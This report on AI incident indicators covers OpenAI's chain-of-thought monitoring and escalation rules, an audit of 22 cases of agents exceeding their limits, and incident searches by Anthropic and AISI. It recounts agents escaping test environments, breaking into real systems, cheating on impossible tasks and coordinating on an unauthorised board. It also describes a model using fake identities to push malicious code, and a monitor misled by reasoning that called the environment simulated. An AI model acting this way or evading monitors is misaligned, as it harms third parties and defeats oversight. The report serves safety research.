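OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In the first stage, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI is also adding decoys that an agent should have no reason to touch, and regular checks that the safeguards still work. These checks are KCIs. OpenAI needed them in July, when it restarted testing with fixes that failed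 within hours.

The company is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a rule would have required the team that saw the message board in May to report it, even if it seemed unimportant. Other planned rules cover which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These rules address the failures in the table more directly than better monitoring does.

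The 30-minute rule will be hard to maintain if false alarms are common. Suppose the monitor wrongly raises its most serious alert for one agent in 1,000 (an invented rate). An experiment with 20,000 agents would then produce 20 false alerts, and checking each for half an hour would take ten hours. Staff might gradually accept weaker evidence that an alert is false. OpenAI did not report in its August documents how many serious alerts have led to a pause.

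## Incident records: what preceded other AI incidents

Testing an indicator requires many incidents, and the Hugging Face intrusion is just one. Public records of AI incidents rarely include the warnings that came before each incident or how often similar warnings occurred without an incident following. However, a few organisations have searched their own logs and published enough data to calculate how often incidents happen.

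### Twenty-two incidents, one of them in ordinary use

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) found 22 cases in which an AI agent acted, or tried to act, outside the limits its operator had set. The search covered January 2025 to September 2026 and included only cases with a first-hand report from a developer, an evaluator or a public body. Twelve cases happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation systems that reached public websites. Only one happened in ordinary use, when an agent deleted a production database in July 2025.

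This is weak evidence that agents are safer in ordinary use, because developers can search transcripts of their own tests for problems but see much less of what agents do on customers' computers.

The 22 cases are also not independent. Six took place in test environments built by one company, Irregular, which evaluates models for several developers. In one scenario, Irregular gave a fictional target company a name that matched a real web domain, and models from more than one developer attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes its customers' later disclosures as the same underlying issue, but Bouke counts each developer's case separately.

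Nineteen of the cases have a known month for both the event and its disclosure. The median gap between the two is three months and the longest is 11. In one case, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and the incident became public on 24 September. Late discovery distorts lead times here as it does in bank data, where the average loss took 251 days to discover.

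Of the 22 incidents, 17 became public between July and September 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and other organisations then searched their own records. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a steep rise, even if agents had misbehaved at a constant rate all year.

### What a capability rating leaves out

Nineteen of the 22 cases involved an open route to the internet. Bouke describes these environments as meant to be isolated, but in one, AISI's July 2026 test, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

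To separate the agent's part in an incident from the environment's, Bouke writes the chance of an incident at each attempt as

*e = a × b*,

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes one such attempt in 2% of its runs. If half of the attempts succeed, 1 run in 100 ends in an incident. If the operator closes the open routes and only 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the rate falls to 1 run in 50,000. The model has the same capability rating in both cases.

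Two experiments that Bouke cites show how much *b* can vary. In one, agents attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and carried it out in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt succeeded. In the other, agents attempted one in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, or 13% of the runs with an attempt.

Capability does affect *b* when there is a barrier to overcome. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which a weaker model might not have found. But Claude models in Irregular's environments reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, then used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Irregular writes that most leading models found the misnamed target easy to exploit. A threshold set for catastrophic hacking ability would be far too high to warn of an attack this simple.

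Incident reports seldom give enough information to estimate *a* or *b*. They describe the attempt that succeeded, but not how many came before it or how many the environment blocked. Suppose one developer's agents made 10,000 attempts and succeeded once, while another's succeeded on their only attempt. Both developers could publish the same report, even though the first has a much more dangerous model and the second a much weaker barrier.

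### Impossible tasks and broken exits

The audit suggests that a task the agent cannot complete within the permitted limits is a simpler warning sign than the agent's capability. At least six of the 22 cases involved such a task, and the reports on nine others are unclear on this point.

The Hugging Face case gives the best measure of this effect. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 7% came from the other 700. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board:

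(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This does not prove that impossibility caused the misconduct, because unsolved tasks may also have kept agents running longer and given them more time to find the board. The ImpossibleBench experiment provides better evidence. It gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human.

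In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration stopped the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and it broke into outside systems after failing to abort. The number of failed requests to stop would be a behavioural indicator that is easy to track, and here it could have given a warning before the attack. Its precision is unknown, because nobody has published how often agents fail to abort and then do nothing harmful.

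Even the basic facts are uncertain. A second person coded the 22 reports without seeing the first coder's answers, and the two coders agreed on whether the task was possible in only 55% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether the report contained enough information to judge.

### One test run in 23,500

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its past hacking tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

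Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. But four of the six runs were attacks on the same company in the same flawed scenario, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The total number of runs is known here, which is rare in this field and allows two calculations that a list of incidents does not. The first is precision, the share of warnings that were followed by an incident. If a possible route to the internet counts as a warning, only 0.004% of the runs with one were followed by a break-in. That is far too low to justify investigating each run by hand, but closing an unneeded connection takes so little effort that the warning is still worth acting on.

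The second is a test of whether a remedy worked. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If its new controls had no effect, another 141,006 runs would have only about a 5% chance of producing no incidents, assuming incidents are independent. That many runs without an incident would be fairly good evidence of improvement, but 1,000 would be almost no evidence.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed a fourth incident, the one in which the model had tried to stop. The first search had missed this incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

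The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of incidents it catches is only 47%. The staff also knew what the four looked like when they designed the search.

The table shows how much the rate depends on what an organisation counts. It includes AISI's test, described below.

| Search or test | Runs or transcripts | Runs with an incident | Rate |
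|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all transcripts searched | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic, first search of hacking tests | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI, seven models on one challenge | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

Most of the 481 million transcripts came from tasks that gave the model little reason to attack anything, so the first rate can't be used to predict what happens in a hacking test. The organisations also counted different events, with Anthropic counting successful break-ins and AISI including failed attempts to deceive or attack people.

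### An alarm that caught something else

AISI was running a routine hacking test in July 2026 when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

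In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The unauthorised behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July, and the alert came on the morning of the 28th. The alert therefore lagged the misconduct by up to three days, but it came before any known harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour, a much better response than most in this report. Detection was partly luck, because the alarm came from the institute's general security monitoring, and the agent set it off by using Tor to get around restrictions on the site that hosted the project. An agent that caused no unusual traffic might have continued for longer.

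Capability indicators could have helped here, although they cannot measure how much of the risk comes from the environment. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Mythos completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in April 2026. If AISI had been required to make a new decision on internet access once a model completed that attack, it would have had about three months to tighten its controls.

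Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. This difference between the models is harder to interpret, because some of the nine runs may have gone wrong because an earlier run did. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

### Incidents that came to light only in hindsight

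No indicator flagged Anthropic's incidents when they happened. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks. Such incidents are hard to detect partly because legitimate actions in a hacking test often look malicious, and Irregular reports that existing monitoring tools flag most of them. It also reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

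Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. A monitor that reads transcripts after the event would have caught two of them. It would probably have missed the third, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic found that the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, had led the monitor to classify the activity as causing no real harm. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. This weakness is important because OpenAI plans to rely heavily on monitors that read reasoning.

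In another case, a developer knew about an incident and did not disclose it. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had known about it for weeks. Twelve days after the researchers' report, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

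Behavioural warnings do sometimes lead to action. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes how staff trying out a long-running model saw failures that its pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. But in the same period, warning signs that OpenAI staff had seen in May did not reach the people handling the July response.

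### Criminals and states

People used AI for hacking well before any developer's ratings indicated a serious risk. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as debugging code and researching targets. OpenAI judged that its models gave the groups only limited extra help. It first rated a model High for cybersecurity two years later.

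The cases in 2025 were more serious. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, it described a campaign by a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 targets and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of key decisions.

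Anthropic's policy at the time treated hacking as an area to watch but set no capability threshold for it, so no test result could have crossed one. Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025, about five months before OpenAI's first High rating. If such ratings are meant to forecast any serious criminal use, they came too late.

The ratings have a different purpose, and OpenAI's framework covers harm on a far larger scale than the extortion of 17 organisations. But these cases can still help developers test their assumptions. If a developer believes that a model can give attackers only minor help, and attackers then use it to do most of the work in an espionage campaign, the developer has probably underestimated the model or the people using it.

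Threat reports cannot provide a rate because they cover only the misuse that a developer detected and chose to publish, and they usually omit how many accounts the developer investigated and how many of those turned out to be innocent. They also miss attackers who run downloaded models on their own computers, since no developer would have a transcript of those attacks. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

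### Why the biology trigger cannot yet be scored

Several developers switched on safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices. Others have followed. Meta found elevated chemical and biological risk in its Muse Spark model and added safeguards before release, according to PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*.

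None of the catastrophes these safeguards are meant to prevent has happened. Bouke's audit contains no biological cases, large or small, but it covers only agents that exceeded their limits. It would therefore leave out a person who asked a chatbot for help with a weapon. Such a person might also fail, or stop at the planning stage, without anyone finding out.

The lack of a catastrophe is almost no evidence about whether the trigger was right. The forecasters who studied the Massachusetts laboratory trial put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at about 0.3%, and at 0.7% if AI proved a great help to novices. If those were the yearly risks from May 2025, when Anthropic first switched on its stronger safeguards, the chance of reaching December 2026 without an outbreak would be 99.5% at the lower risk and 98.9% at the higher. It would take about 750 years without an outbreak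 to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1.

An absence of incidents could mean that safeguards worked or that they weren't needed, so smaller events would be more informative. Developers could publish how many biology conversations their classifiers blocked, how many of those showed a real intention to cause harm on review, and how far the person had got. Anthropic may already have a useful comparison, because its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap. Searching the conversations that went unscreened during the gap could show what people tried to do without that protection, although it would miss anyone who took the advice and carried on elsewhere.

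### What databases and reporting laws count

The best-known public collections of AI incidents count news stories and submitted reports, so they are a poor measure of how often models misbehave. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news coverage. It labels an event an "incident" if harm has occurred and a "hazard" if harm is only plausible.

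The OECD's monitor can apply these labels loosely. In *Google Accused of Using Gemini AI for Unlawful User Surveillance* (2025), it counts a lawsuit's allegation as an incident because the lawsuit describes harm that is already happening. The Hugging Face intrusion has the same label in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*. A count that weights both events equally cannot be compared with a model's hacking score. The hazard category is closer to a forecast than to a record of near misses. In *Google's Gemini Spark Leak Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026), for example, the hazard is that an AI agent might cause harm if Google released it without safeguards.

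Entries in the AI Incident Database, which groups reports of harm by event, are worded more cautiously. The entry on *Muse Spark 1.1* states that a Meta model "reportedly" exploited a flaw in a real service during a test with Irregular. But the database lists this as a separate incident from Anthropic's, although Irregular traces both to the same issue. Neither collection includes events that nobody has made public or records how many times a model was used without trouble.

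Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out California's Senate Bill 53, says the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks as well as reduce them. According to the study, the state still has to decide how to handle incident reports, among other things. It recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

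The legal definitions of an incident are narrow. As enacted in 2025, Senate Bill 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Most of Bouke's 22 cases would probably not qualify. The European Union's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. These definitions make sense for deciding when a government must respond urgently, but they leave out the near misses that would be most useful for testing indicators.

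New York's RAISE Act covers models based partly on the computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that computing power is a poor guide to the risk from agents, which also depends on their tools, their autonomy and where people use them. They add that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that there is no agreed standard for what an AI incident is. A developer that searches its logs for incidents could therefore report more of them and appear more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

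### Whether capability scores track incident rates

A benchmark measures what a model can do under fixed conditions, but not the barriers around it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) therefore does not use hacking scores to estimate the chance of an incident. To test directly whether scores predict incidents, researchers would need each model's score from before the incidents, the number of runs in which it had an opportunity to misbehave, and a count of incidents under one definition.

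The nearest substitute is an AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| OpenAI model | Tried to deliver | Anthropic model | Tried to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
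| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with capability, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer a plausible reason. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm or the rules. A more capable model that reasoned the same way would overcome more of those obstacles.

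Anthropic's later models do not fit the pattern. Their rates fell sharply after Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested. Astra's rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Eight models from two companies are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of differences in training.

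In a separate Anthropic experiment, a less capable model tried to cross the boundary of its test environment most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, did so in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's pre-release audits, which tested behaviour rather than capability, gave no warning of misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution. When it built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, more than twice the rate of any other model tested. The test would have singled out Mythos 5 if Anthropic had run it earlier, but Anthropic knew to look for this behaviour only because of the incidents.

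A model's answers to direct questions are a poor substitute for observing its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attempt to insert malicious code, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with all 16 pieces, it continued the attack every time.
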